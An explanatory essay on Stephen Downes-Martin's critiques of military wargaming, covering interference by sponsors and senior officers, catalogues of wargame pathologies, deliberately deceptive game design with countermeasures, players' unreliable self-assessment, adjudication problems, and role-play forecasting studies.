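# Stephen Downes-Martin's critiques of wargaming: interference, player behavior and false lessons

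## How professional wargames work and how they can fail

Stephen Downes-Martin is a physicist by training who was a research professor at the US Naval War College from 2001 to 2015. He argues that professional wargames, which armed forces and defense ministries use to train officers and examine plans, often mislead the people who pay for them. In his best-known article, *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (2014), he blames senior people who interfere with a game's design. In a 2009 talk, *Wargame players don’t know that they don’t know*, he argued that players cannot reliably show what they would do in a real war, and that a single game can provide evidence against a plan but never for it.

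The argument matters to anyone who reads the common claim that "a wargame showed" something. *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (Peck, 2025) covered a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered a cyber exercise whose organizers wanted Washington to prepare for attacks that stop short of open war. A reader cannot tell from either headline who commissioned the event, whether anyone played China with a real chance of winning, or who decided what each attack achieved. The organizers may have done all of this well, but if Downes-Martin is right, the worth of the result depends on whether they did.

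### A game from commission to report

The term "wargame" has no single accepted definition, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). NATO defines it as a simulation of a military operation by whatever means, but the ministry prefers another wording because NATO's leaves out the players. Like the Naval War College, Downes-Martin uses the definition in Peter Perla's book *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), which describes a wargame as a model of conflict without real forces, in which the decisions of opposing players change the course of events. This excludes fleet exercises with real ships and computer simulations that run by themselves. Downes-Martin also concludes that a game can produce information about how people decide, but not findings about physical facts, such as the chance that a missile hits its target, because those are inputs to the game.

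Suppose an admiral plans to supply an island garrison in wartime with twelve small cargo ships instead of three large ones, and wants to know where the plan might break. The admiral is the sponsor, the officer who commissions the game and will use its results. The request goes to a wargaming center, which appoints a game director, who is responsible for designing, running and reporting the game. *War Gamers' Handbook*, by Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues, divides the work at the Naval War College into eight phases and allows about nine months between the request and the play of a major game. The first two months go largely to finding out what the sponsor needs, which is hard because sponsors often describe the symptoms of a problem and miss its cause. "Test the supply plan" is too broad, so after several conversations the admiral and the director agree that the game should find the points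 at which an enemy could stop the supplies, and the choices a commander would face there.

The director's team then recruits players and divides them into cells, groups that act together, usually under a senior officer. The Blue cell plays the admiral's own side and the Red cell plays the enemy. A control cell, or White cell, runs the game and plays everyone else, from allied governments to higher headquarters. On the first morning of play, Blue orders its ships to sail at night in four groups of three. Red sits in another room and cannot see the routes. It puts submarines in a northern strait and aims its missiles at the island's only port.

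Umpires now decide the combined result of these orders, a step called adjudication. They may use fixed rules, computer models or their own judgment. Burns and colleagues compare the strictest kind of adjudication to chess and the freest to judging an art show. Here the umpires rule that the submarines sink two ships and that the missiles close the port for four days. Blue has ten ships left but can't unload them at the port. It can wait, turn back, or try to land the cargo over a beach. Red then moves again, and the game ends after three days and six such moves.

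Throughout the game, analysts record each order and should also record the reasons for it. They might then tell the admiral something about decisions, such as that Blue twice held ships back because nobody had settled who could authorize a beach landing. They should not report that the plan would lose one ship in six, because that figure came from the umpires.

The score is also hard to trust because umpires in freely adjudicated games often know which situation the sponsor needs to see next, and they may work backward from it to decide who sank whom. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) accepts this as a legitimate way to run a game and find defects in a plan, but he concludes that such games cannot show who would win. Rubel was then chairman of the college's wargaming department, and Burns and colleagues describe free adjudication as frequent at the college. So even a well-run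 game from one of the best-known centers may have an outcome that is unsuitable as a forecast.

### Games that train and games that find things out

Appleget, Kline and Burks distinguish three purposes of defense wargames. Educational and experiential games are for the players, who learn or practice something. Analytic games are for the sponsor, who wants findings and recommendations. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly distinguishes "learning" games from "discovery" games. Downes-Martin's critique mainly concerns analytic games. In the 2009 talk, he described their aim as finding out something new about human decision making that the organizers could not learn just by asking a group of senior officers.

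The same mistake does different damage in training and discovery games. If the supply game were a training event and the umpires sank two ships that would have got through in reality, the officers in the Blue cell would still have practiced making decisions after losses. In a discovery game, the error goes into a report that may influence which ships a navy buys.

Training games escape only part of the critique, though, because the officers who play them may learn false lessons along with the sound ones. Rubel argues more generally that people gain knowledge from a game whatever its stated purpose, and that the question is whether the knowledge is valid.

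### Where the critique began

Downes-Martin came to wargaming from computer simulation. His *Resume* lists a doctorate in theoretical physics from King's College London in 1979, followed by work on artificial intelligence for defense clients. In the late 1980s he built models of human and organizational behavior for the US Army's combat training simulators. After joining the Naval War College, he served in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2012, advising commanders on how to assess the progress of the war. He is now an independent scholar and consultant. He says he studies how people manipulate decision aids, including wargames, to deceive leaders, and how leaders use the same aids to deceive themselves. Much of his evidence is what he saw while running wargames.

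The critique began with a short unpublished essay, "Wargaming Pathologies", written in 2003 by Downes-Martin's colleague Rubel, who then directed research and analysis in the college's wargaming department. Rubel complained that the Defense Department routinely misused wargames, and he set out five broad types of misuse with remedies. Downes-Martin expanded the list fourfold. Colleagues continued the discussion, partly during a large wargame at the college that October, and CNA, a Virginia research organization that works for the US Navy, published the results the following year. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) includes Rubel's essay and Downes-Martin's list as separate appendices. Rubel and Downes-Martin are among the report's seven authors.

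The authors write that they settled on 21 pathologies in five groups. The list as printed has 20:

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Purpose (4) | The event is not a game; it has no clear objectives; it has clear objectives but no connection to them; the objectives are impossible or unsuitable |
| Politics (5) | The outcome is fixed in advance; people avoid cultural or political risk; players have a bad attitude; the game offends preconceived notions; players are unqualified |
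| Design (4) | The mechanics of play do not match the objectives; players do not know the concept or equipment; the game ignores political consequences; the game ignores political limits |
| Assessment (2) | Simplifications are inappropriate; controllers wave problems away without a record |
| Analysis (5) | Analysts declare that the game "validated the concept"; somebody rejects inconvenient conclusions; an impatient sponsor settles for the first quick summary; opinions stand in for analysis; analysts lack data from the players |

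The first entry, "not a game", was also the first in Rubel's essay, and he considered it the most fundamental. Insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, a "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Suppose the admiral's officers had spent their three days discussing the supply plan, and someone had then written in the report that "the game demonstrated" the value of small ships. The officers would not have played out any ship movements or battles. Rubel tells the two kinds of event apart by their reports, which deal with plans, decisions and battle outcomes after a wargame, but with what people said after a BOGSAT.

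Rubel saw two causes. Sometimes nobody defines the objectives rigorously enough to design a game around them, and a seminar replaces the game. Disciplined design can fix that. In other cases the sponsor wants to control the result, so the planning and evaluation are done beforehand and hand-picked participants discuss the output. Rubel thought this second cause probably couldn't be fixed while large procurement programs and careers were at stake. The most he could suggest was a kind of wargaming inspector general, set up by the Defense Department or, failing that, by Congress.

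A discussion meeting can be useful, but Rubel objects to calling it a wargame, because the name lends it the authority of real games. Professionals do not always keep the two apart. Burns and colleagues list workshops, where experts meet to discuss a problem, among the types of "war game events" that the Naval War College runs. Thirteen years after the CNA report, a working group under Downes-Martin still thought it necessary to advise gamers not to call other events wargames.

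Hand-waving, in the fourth group of the list, happens in real games when umpires allow something that breaks the rules or the laws of physics, or that nobody has shown to be possible. In the supply game, they might let Blue land all its cargo on the beach in one day because there was no time to work out the logistics. This can be justified, for instance when a game examines equipment that does not yet exist. But if nobody writes the assumption down, an analyst who doesn't know about it will report that beach landings solved the problem, instead of discounting the results that depended on it. Rubel recommends that the game director make umpires record their major assumptions.

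Computer models can hide similar assumptions from the umpires. Rubel recalled a college game in which Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the model, the Rand Strategic Assessment System, gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 percent effectiveness at night. Its programmers had apparently written that part before night vision goggles and infrared imaging came into use. The staff caught the error only because expert players refused to believe the results. Rubel worried about what decisions others had based on the same model in the meantime.

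The entry on ignoring political limits covers players who assume, for example, that their government would approve a pre-emptive attack. A game that Rubel described in 2006 fits this entry. The college's Global War Game of 2000 put Blue on the brink of war, where it had to act fast to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group of experts in the control cell played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they made quick, aggressive decisions, and Blue struck first and won overwhelmingly. Afterward, the game was judged to have proved the value of computer networks in speeding up command. Rubel thought the play of the national leadership was so unrealistic that it invalidated any conclusion of that kind. The networks may well have been useful, but the game could not show it, because the politicians' speed resulted from the way the directors ran the game.

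### What the list rests on

The authors compiled their list by, in their words, "essentially, remembering past failures of games we were familiar with" and extrapolating from there. They said the method's most serious limitation was that it "lacked a theoretical basis". Such memories are good evidence that a failure can happen, but they can't show how often, since nobody counted the games that went well. Relying on memory also leaves gaps. Rubel's essay describes at some length how directors skip days or weeks of game time to finish on schedule, which forces umpires to assume decisions that the players never made, but the printed list has no entry for this.

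Weuve and colleagues therefore organized the main body of the report around the parts of a game instead. They added to the elements in Perla's book to make ten, from objectives and scenario to the audience for the results, and listed ways each could fail and questions for the designer to ask. This approach makes it harder to overlook a whole area. A designer who examines the rules and models separately from the players might find flaws like one they describe in a computerized training game. A naval officer kept his radars off until he saw the computer switch from two-minute turns to thirty-second ones. He then knew that missiles were on the way and switched the radars on. But the new scheme did not bring new evidence. Weuve and colleagues had looked for a theory of game design and found little, and they did not claim that their approach was strictly scientific.

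It thus remained unclear how common bad games were, and in 2006 Rubel explained why this was hard to determine. Amateurs and even con artists could produce large, expensive games that looked successful but were worthless. He complained that gamers had no accepted criteria for telling good games from bad, so organizational politics too often decided whether a game was considered a success. He did not conclude that most games were fatally flawed.

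In the CNA report, Weuve and colleagues call a wargame healthy if it meets objectives that a game can realistically address, and unhealthy if it does not. They define a pathology as the reason a game fails to meet those objectives. They also accept that winning support for a doctrine can be a realistic objective, so a game that wins support for a bad doctrine seems to count as healthy. They partly recognize this problem, warning that a healthy game could still have "noxious side effects".

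Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues later examined that case in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017). They proposed that the opposite of a valid and useful wargame is a "malign" one, which appears valid and deceives the decision maker into poor decisions. An admiral can throw away an obviously botched report on the supply plan but may order the twelve ships after reading a convincing but misleading one. In the mildest cases, the group wrote, the people behind such a game believe they are right and want to keep out anything that might contradict them.

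## Interference by the boss, the senior players and the sponsor

A game can produce a misleading report on the supply plan without anyone lying. Suppose that on the second morning the admiral's deputy decides Blue is taking too long to find the submarines and tells the umpires to reveal them. In *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor* (2014), Downes-Martin argues that senior people frequently try to change games in this way and that they damage the results. These people are the game director's own superiors, the senior officers who lead the cells, and the sponsor and the sponsor's staff. He compares the three groups to the witches in *Macbeth*, and a director who gives in to them to Macbeth himself, who does well for a while and then comes to a bad end.

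Downes-Martin argues that the boss, the senior players and the sponsor lack the skill to redesign a game and have a stake in how it comes out. So when they change the design, even if they mean well, anyone who relies on the report has good reason to doubt it.

To support his claim that these people lack the skill to design games, Downes-Martin cites a chapter in Garry Wills's book on leadership, *Certain Trumpets*. He takes from it that specialists who leave their work to run an organization rarely perform as well when they return. One chapter of a general book is weak support for this, and he cites no study of wargamers who became managers. But his argument hardly needs that evidence, because only the director's superiors are likely to have designed games in the past. By his account, senior players and sponsors usually never have, and experience such as commanding a fleet doesn't teach game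 design.

He also claims that senior people don't notice the gap. He cites the psychologist Ellen Langer's 1975 paper on the "illusion of control", in which people treated games of chance as if skill could affect them, and later work on overconfidence in war. He infers that officers with a record of success overestimate their control over new situations, especially when luck matters. In a footnote, he adds that most readers will apply this to everyone except themselves. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to confident game directors.

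The argument about conflict of interest is based on a book about scientific fraud by David Goodstein of the California Institute of Technology. In nearly all the cases he examined, Goodstein found that the scientists thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects an experiment to come out exactly the same twice. The third risk factor fits wargames very well, since most large games are played only once, and players who repeated one would have learned from the first attempt. Career pressure is common when a game concerns a new ship or doctrine. Whether the sponsor already believes in an answer varies by game.

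However, Goodstein started with known frauds and looked back, and the same three factors may also be common in honest work. Suppose one game in a hundred is fraudulent, and all three factors are present in every fraudulent game and in half of the honest ones. A game with all three would still be honest about 98 times out of 100. In 2014, Downes-Martin didn't claim that the factors showed manipulation. He asked directors only to accept that the factors might be present, and to keep stakeholders away from the design partly for their own protection against charges of manipulation. Similarly, a judge steps down from a relative's case without anyone having to show that the judge would have been unfair. Two years later, Downes-Martin went further and wrote that self-deception, at least, was likely among the senior people involved. Goodstein's factors can't support that claim unless we know how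 common they are in honest games.

### Three incidents

Downes-Martin's evidence that interference does real damage comes from his own career. In one major game, the sponsor's action officer, the staff officer who handles a game from day to day, and a senior leader above the director together forced through design changes halfway through play. The director objected strongly and backed the objections with analysis. The game lost information that the sponsor needed, and nobody could relate events before the changes to those after them. In the supply game, too, Blue's caution on the first day and boldness on the second would no longer be responses to the same problem once the umpires had revealed the submarines.

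In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a cell redesigned the game during play. The director lacked the skill and courage to object, and the sponsor, a four-star officer on active duty, got much poorer results. Downes-Martin calls it disingenuous to excuse such interference as a matter of seniority. The excuse is especially weak here, because the sponsor outranked the retired officer.

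In the remaining incident, the problem was that the sponsor was too far removed from the game, not that anyone had tampered with its design. The sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what the sponsor's top objective was and saw no need for the two to meet. Downes-Martin refused to continue until they did. At the meeting, the sponsor flatly contradicted the staff, and a game on the objective they had given would have been useless to him.

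Downes-Martin does not name or date these games, so the other people involved can't give their side. For the two redesigns, readers have only his judgment that the original plan would have worked better. *Your boss, players and sponsor* (2012), his notes for an earlier conference talk, includes the incidents involving the retired officer and the mistaken staff, but only a general warning about changes forced from above. The incidents are good evidence that such things happen, but they don't show how often. He also gives no cases in which a senior officer rescued a bad design, though there are surely some.

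### Four questions and a signed paper

Downes-Martin's remedy, which he calls objectives analysis, starts before anyone designs anything. The director insists on an interview of about an hour with the sponsor in person, with the action officer in the room, and asks four questions in a fixed order:

1. "What do you want?" The sponsor has usually answered this in the original request, and the director does not argue.
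2. "Why do you want it?" The director follows each answer by asking why that is important, until the sponsor's priorities are clear. The director also finds out whom the sponsor hopes to influence with the results, and by when.
3. "Why don't you have it?" The reasons why nobody has solved the problem yet tend to bring out hidden agendas, political pressures and earlier attempts that failed.
4. "When are you rotating out of here?" Most senior officers change posts after a year or two, and a report that arrives after the sponsor has left is unlikely to have any effect. The date therefore limits the size of the game. The director asks the same about the action officer.

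The director then writes up the answers in one to three pages, which the sponsor corrects or signs, and draws a diagram of them for the designers. Downes-Martin reproduces part of a diagram from a real game about sea basing, which means supporting a landing from ships offshore instead of from bases on land. The top of the diagram shows the request to examine what a sea base would need to land a brigade-sized force against opposition, and reasons branch out below it. One reason is that a sea base is easier to protect than a land base. This matters because ships can disperse more easily, and that matters because the sponsor wants to keep the options for landing forces as flexible as possible.

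Designers can learn from the nouns in these entries who has to be in the game, from the verbs what they must be able to do, and from the adjectives what they are like. According to one entry, countries that host land bases may deny or delay a deployment. To reflect this, a game needs somebody to play or simulate the host governments, and they must be able to refuse. A designer who saw only the request at the top could easily leave them out.

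Other gamers start in a similar way. In *Is It a Wargame?*, Sepinsky (2021), CNA's lead wargame designer, lists three sets of opening questions, about what the sponsor's organization wants to be able to do afterward, what the players should pursue and produce, and what limits the game must respect. They cover many of the same topics, but none is as blunt as "Why don't you have it?"

Once the objectives are settled, the director recruits the cell leaders. Downes-Martin insists on "recruit" rather than "invite". The director explains the objectives and the design to each candidate, adopts any good ideas while there is still time, and asks for a commitment to play the game as designed. The director should replace a candidate who won't commit, or send them to the sponsor if they are essential to the game. If a cell leader still tries to redesign the game during play, the director says that the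 idea has obvious merit but conflicts with the sponsor's objectives, and asks the cell to return to the agreed design. If that fails, the director halts the game, calls in the sponsor and the director's own superiors, and tells them what harm the change is likely to do and that the report must record it.

If the director's superiors then give a direct order to make the change, Downes-Martin recommends that the director obey. It is hard to see what else he could have recommended in a military organization, but the only safeguard left is a paragraph in the report describing the change. That paragraph can still be useful, because a reader who knows that the umpires revealed the submarines on the second day can discount what Blue did afterward. But the director has to write it while working for the person who gave the order.

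Downes-Martin wants directors to have no career stake in the outcome, funding that the sponsor does not control, and superiors who trust them and will back them against interference, including interference by those same superiors. The last condition is awkward because it relies on superiors to restrain themselves, so much of the remedy depends on the director's courage. Downes-Martin admits that a weak director may prefer to give in and gamble that the sponsor will move to another post before noticing that the results are bad.

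### How to build a game that deceives

In *Wargaming to Deceive the Sponsor*, a 2016 conference paper that he and colleagues later reprinted, Downes-Martin asked how to design a game that would fool a skeptical sponsor. He thought a sponsor who wants "validation" was too easy a target. He drew on deception research, which held that relaxed people stick to what they already believe and people under severe pressure seize on whatever confirms it. The easiest to mislead are those in between, who need to decide and have time to take in new information. A deceiver would therefore add objectives to worry a relaxed sponsor, or delay the schedule to calm a frantic one.

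Players are open to manipulation too. A deceiver could begin with a vague scenario that hints at the desired conclusion, then answer every request for information with masses of detail. First impressions tend to stick, and surplus information makes people more confident without making them more accurate. This would look like good service to the sponsor. Downes-Martin points out that players perform best in the same alert state in which they are easiest to deceive, so a designer can't remove the danger just by making the game less stressful.

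Downes-Martin infers most of this from general psychology. He once caught two officers from the same community, playing on opposite sides, secretly passing each other information to influence their commanders. But he reports no game in which a designer used the other tricks, and no experiment testing whether they would work.

The next year, he chaired a working group of 17 people at a meeting of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defense analysts. The group started from a hypothesis in his 2016 paper that the opposite of a good game is a deliberately malign one, not a poor one. It split into two teams, and both asked what characterizes games that make a difference to the Defense Department. One team considered well-intentioned games that turned out well, and then the obstacles to them. The other worked out how to create ill-intentioned games that would mislead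 decision makers, and then how to stop them. In each team, members proposed answers, silently sorted them into clusters and then debated what the clusters meant. John Lillard, a member, compared the two approaches to machining a metal part from a block and building a mold to cast it.

The second team described specific ways to abuse a wargame, such as leaving cyberattacks and electronic warfare out of a game about missile targeting, putting a concept's advocates among the umpires, or letting the sponsor lead Blue. A careless designer could do any of these by accident, and Gene Visco, another member, noted that some of the abuses might happen by chance. This makes the list more useful, because a reviewer can object to an advocate among the umpires without accusing anyone of fraud.

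The team proposed 29 countermeasures. The most important is an independent board with real power, which would examine a game's objectives, assumptions, design, adjudication and analysis. Downes-Martin had already warned in 2016 that the board must include outsiders, because sister organizations might approve each other's games without proper scrutiny. The team also wanted sponsors and other key stakeholders to play in the Red cell and stay out of the Blue cell and adjudication. An admiral who plays Red and tries to sink the twelve cargo ships may learn things about the plan that staff officers would not volunteer.

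Merle Robinson, also in the group, estimated that the checklists and reviews would add about 20 percent to the time and cost of developing a game. That seems reasonable for a game that will influence which ships a navy buys, but excessive for a small one. The group expected some people to object that malign games are not a problem for the department, and replied that this "assumes away human nature and the history of intellectual fraud". Human nature is a good enough reason for precautions, but it doesn't show how common malign games are, and the group gave no count.

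Its members did not agree on the main cause, either. Lillard blamed sponsors who can't or won't give a game the time, experts and attention it needs. John Hanley, who had worked on naval wargames since the 1980s, thought misuse came mainly from decision makers and much less often from game design. A review board can do little when an admiral ignores a sound report.

### How close should the sponsor be?

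Many gamers want sponsors to be more involved. Ellie Bartels, then at the RAND Corporation, advised sponsors in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016) to work closely with designers, take part as much as their schedules allow, and welcome it when Blue loses. In the foreword to Bae's *Forging Wargamers* (2022), James Sterrett of the US Army Command and General Staff College writes that sponsors need to participate in games to understand their results. The working group's "benign games" team wanted the sponsor involved from the design to the final report. The team that planned malign games used shutting the decision maker out until the final briefing as a method of deception, which suggests that it also thought involvement makes decision makers harder to deceive.

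None of this contradicts Downes-Martin outright. His procedure begins with an hour of the sponsor's time, and he expects directors to use their expertise to tell inappropriate interference from "justifiable oversight". His procedure suggests that advice is oversight if it arrives during the design and serves the signed objectives, while changes that are imposed during play or work against those objectives are interference.

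This test fits most of the advice to sponsors. Bartels accepts design changes during play, because sticking rigidly to a plan can slow the game and produce less useful data. But she wants the designers to be the ones who make the changes, and to do so carefully and explain how the findings are affected. An admiral who points out that the supply game has no host governments is exercising oversight, even on the second morning, as long as the director can still decide how to respond.

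The test is weaker when the director has interests too. Bartels points out that many designers are contractors who want to please current and future clients, while others work in offices under pressure to support a party line. A director with such interests may accept a harmful change or dismiss a sensible one as interference, and in the 2014 article nobody else can judge. The working group's independent board is a better safeguard than the director's courage because it can overrule both the director and the sponsor.

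It also fails if the signed objectives already contain the sponsor's bias. Downes-Martin sees a clear conflict of interest when sponsors who want to advocate a preconceived answer try to influence the design. Yet Rubel describes winning support for a concept as a common reason to hold a game, and Weuve and colleagues consider this a realistic goal if the audience respects gaming and has not made up its mind, though they still count an outcome fixed in advance as a failure. These views are compatible if the sponsor may choose the topic and the audience but not the result. Rubel mentions a joint game that showed that no US service had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defenses to support an early airborne assault. Even a game meant to build agreement can produce such bad news, as long as Blue can fail.

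The working group listed four conditions for a valid game, one of which was that the sponsor accepts it as valid. A malign game would still fail, because the group also required honest and complete reporting. But an honest game would become invalid if the sponsor rejected it, which gives a director a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. The group made this problem worse by advising gamers to keep design and play as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, without letting those preconceptions drive either. A director can't do both if the supply plan has a flaw that the admiral has never imagined.

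Sponsors' acceptance does matter. Sepinsky recalls rigorous games that had no lasting effect on their sponsors, and hastily assembled ones that made sponsors think hard about their plans. Downes-Martin's paper in the working group's report deals with this better than the group's definition. He considers a game valid if its objectives suit gaming, its design fits those objectives and the players follow the design. He treats the sponsor's acceptance as part of the game's usefulness. If the admiral rejects a sound report because it contains bad news about the twelve ships, the game was still valid, but the navy got no use out of it.

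## Whether players' decisions show what people would really do

Suppose nobody interferes with the supply game, and the analysts report honestly that Blue twice held its ships back. In his 2009 talk, Downes-Martin argued that the game still can't settle whether a real commander would do the same. He said that players overrate their own expertise, can't predict their own decisions, are even worse at predicting a foreign enemy's, and play to please their superiors.

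### Experts in things nobody has done

The point about expertise comes from a 1999 paper by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. They gave students tests of humor, grammar and logic and asked them to estimate how they ranked. Students in the bottom quarter ranked around the 12th percentile on average but put themselves around the 62nd. Students in the top quarter placed themselves slightly too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice that they lack it.

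Sponsors often want discovery games about new ideas, in which hardly anyone is an expert. Downes-Martin concluded that such games fill up with players who wrongly think they are experts. In one game, UC-04, several players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more novel concepts. A sponsor may then believe the game showed how skilled officers would use a concept, when it showed how beginners would struggle to use it. That result is useful for planning training but is a poor basis for judging the concept.

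He recommended that directors include only a few new concepts in a game and play it repeatedly with the same core players, so that those players gain some experience. Before the game, players should read about the concepts, rate their own knowledge and perhaps take a test. Analysts should then qualify each move according to how much the cell that made it knew about the concepts.

In 2002, the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller disputed Kruger and Dunning's findings, arguing that much of the pattern could arise even if unskilled people were no worse than others at judging themselves. If everyone guessed that they ranked at the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter would overrate itself by nearly 50 points and the top quarter would underrate itself by nearly 30, though nobody knew their rank any better than anyone else. Kruger and Dunning replied that the weakest students still overrated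 themselves after a correction for chance errors in the test scores, and the argument about causes has continued.

The advice to test players holds up whichever side is right, because self-ratings are a poor guide to skill on both accounts. Downes-Martin also said that anyone who claims world-class expertise in a novel concept is probably middling, but the research doesn't support this. By his own summary, people who placed themselves in the top quarter tended to belong there. The concept's novelty is a better reason to doubt such claims, since nobody can have much experience of something that nobody has done.

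### Predicting one's own decisions, and the enemy's

Downes-Martin based his broadest claim on a 2006 article about intelligence failures over Iraq by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis wrote that "people are not aware of the reasons that move them", and that even an introspective person with an incentive to do so can't estimate how they would have behaved with different information. Downes-Martin argued that players in a wargame have to make exactly this kind of estimate. The officers in the Blue cell know they are in a classroom in peacetime. They imagine a war and decide what to do in it, and analysts then treat the decision as a sign of what officers would do in a real one. He thought the problem was especially serious for nuclear war or a major war with China, which no player has experienced.

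One passage in an article about intelligence is weak evidence for such a broad claim about games. The passage also concerns how well people can estimate their own behavior. Whether they behave differently in a game is a separate question, and the best-known reply to Downes-Martin depends on the answer.

Downes-Martin also inferred that people who can't predict their own decisions can hardly predict anyone else's. This doesn't follow, since a person may judge a colleague more accurately than themselves, and he cited no research on it. His practical reasons for doubting such predictions are stronger. American officers in the Red cell may decide as Americans would, a mistake called mirror imaging. Emigrants from the enemy's country may have political agendas and trouble getting security clearances, and they may know little about how its government makes decisions. He asked how many disgruntled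 Americans are experts on the political and military culture of the United States. American specialists who can get a clearance are rare, and a sponsor can only assume that they are right.

If Red uses its submarines and missiles as dangerously as it can, the game may show the admiral weaknesses in the plan, whatever the real enemy is like. But the Red cell's choice is very weak evidence of whether that enemy would dare to sink supply ships. Downes-Martin therefore wanted Red to base its play on its capabilities and ignore any cultural habits that would restrain it.

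His remaining claim, that players "game the game", is based on his own experience. Players want to win, and they want to show that their service has the best weapons and ideas, which he called their "pet rocks". They also know what would irritate their superiors, such as letting the enemy sink an aircraft carrier. A badly designed game makes this worse. For example, if a game is meant to study how leaders might de-escalate a war but its rules reward winning battles, the players will escalate.

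He recommended publishing victory conditions that match the game's objectives and giving players credit for revealing the risks of their own choices. Under these rules, the Blue commander in the supply game could earn credit by explaining what would sink the convoy. Playing to please does not always distort a game, however, because officers have superiors and careers in wartime too. An officer who protects a carrier for the wrong reasons in a game might do the same in a war.

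### Umpires who have to invent the world

In *Adjudication*, a 2011 conference talk followed by a 2013 article of the same title, Downes-Martin discussed the umpires. When ships and aircraft fight, umpires can use physics and statistics from past battles to work out the possible outcomes before choosing one. But nobody has statistics on an information campaign during a regional nuclear war because, by his count, there have been no such wars. The umpires have to decide what could happen, then what did happen, and then what to tell each side.

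To steer the players toward the sponsor's problem, the umpires must also guess what the players will do next, which is what the game was supposed to find out. Yet the umpires know no more about such a war than the players do. Downes-Martin asked why the umpires' advisers aren't playing if they really are better experts. He concluded that the umpires are the dominant players in such a game, and called them the *diabolus in machina*, the devil in the machine.

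Suppose the umpires in the supply game rule that the loss of two ships makes the island's government panic and ask for a ceasefire. When Blue gives its next order, it is responding to the umpires' theory of the island's politics. An analyst who reports only the order will attribute to Blue a decision that the umpires largely caused.

The article applies this criticism only to games that explore unfamiliar situations, not to games that teach officers about well-understood ones. It attributes the unreliable results to two errors: assuming that umpires are impartial, and making players' decisions the main product of the game.

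The talk proposed a remedy for each. Analysts should study the umpires and their advisers as they study the other players, recording what they believed and why they chose each outcome. The game should become a "signaling game", in which every action also sends a message. At each move, analysts record what a side meant to convey, what it wanted its opponent to do, and what it believed about both sides. After the next move, they compare this with what the opponent understood and did. If Blue holds its ships back to show restraint and Red takes this as fear and attacks, the main finding is that Red misunderstood Blue.

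Downes-Martin preferred this approach because research on perception suggests that beliefs form quickly and survive contrary evidence. He hypothesized that officers would therefore bring much the same beliefs to a real crisis, even if they made different decisions there. A 2009 nuclear game at the Naval War College, sponsored jointly with US Strategic Command, used the signaling design but did not analyze the umpires as players. Its content is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether the design produced better information.

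If the hypothesis is right and people don't know what moves them, they can't reliably tell an analyst, yet the 2009 talk recommended that players explain their decisions. According to a diagram in the 2011 talk, statements about beliefs are unreliable. Comparing messages with responses is therefore better than just interviewing players, though analysts still need somebody to tell them what each message meant. If beliefs form quickly, some beliefs seen in a game may come from the first morning's briefing rather than from an officer's career. Analysts could separate the two only by asking players before the briefing what they think of the enemy.

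Replacing the umpires with a computer would not help much, because programmers would have to write down rules that nobody knows. Naval War College authors argued in War on the Rocks that more technology does not necessarily make a game more rigorous. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from CSIAC, a US Defense Department information center, predicts that human umpires will remain but have better tools.

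### Making people react

The strongest reply to Downes-Martin is that a game makes people react to events, even if only inside an artificial world, rather than asking them to predict how they would react. In the 2017 report by Downes-Martin and colleagues, Perla credits this argument to Ed McGrady, who had worked with him at CNA. For example, the umpires might tell the Blue commander that two ships have sunk and the port is closed. The commander then has to decide what to do while Red prepares its next move and the rest of the cell waits for orders.

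Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, explain why players' decisions might resemble those they would make in real life. Readers of a novel can't affect what happens, but players have to act, and they feel responsible for the results in front of their colleagues. They support this with research on how people process fiction. In one experiment, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president, as if they had briefly doubted it. Perla and McGrady admit that the experiment "doesn't prove much".

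Perla and McGrady also concede that nobody dies in a wargame, and that players may do things they would otherwise avoid because "it's only a game". They mainly claim that games change the people who play them, which could be true even if the players behaved unrealistically. Downes-Martin, who wanted wargaming to become more of a science, read an early draft and objected that *Mein Kampf* was also a narrative with a powerful effect on its audience. Perla and McGrady report his objection and leave open how to balance narrative truth with scientific truth.

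Some defenders of wargaming value it for the judgment officers develop rather than for accurate forecasts. An article in the US Army War College's War Room (2026) makes this case for the navy's games before the Second World War. This is a good defense of training games, but the admiral who wants to know whether a commander would hold ships back needs some connection between what people do in a game and what they do outside it.

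### Testing role-players against real conflicts

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested whether such a connection exists. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) used six real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognize, including a nurses' strike and a quarrel over pay in American football. Participants were given a short list of possible decisions and had to choose the one the parties had actually reached. Some read a description and used their own judgment. Others were game theorists, specialists in the mathematics of strategic choice. The rest, mostly students, each played one person in the dispute and argued it out with the others, typically for up to an hour.

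The role-players reached the real decision in 64 percent of 158 attempts. The game theorists were right in 37 percent of 99 forecasts, and people using unaided judgment were right in 28 percent of 207, about the same as random guessing. Green ran the role-plays for two of the disputes himself and took the results for the other four from earlier work by J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues.

Ido Erev and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green responded in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005) by adding three disputes of types that game theorists had themselves written about. He left out one of the original six, about a drug company's board, because the opposing parties had not interacted. This lowered the game theorists' average, since they had been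 right 84 percent of the time on that dispute and had beaten the role-players. In the remaining eight, the role-players did best every time:

| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
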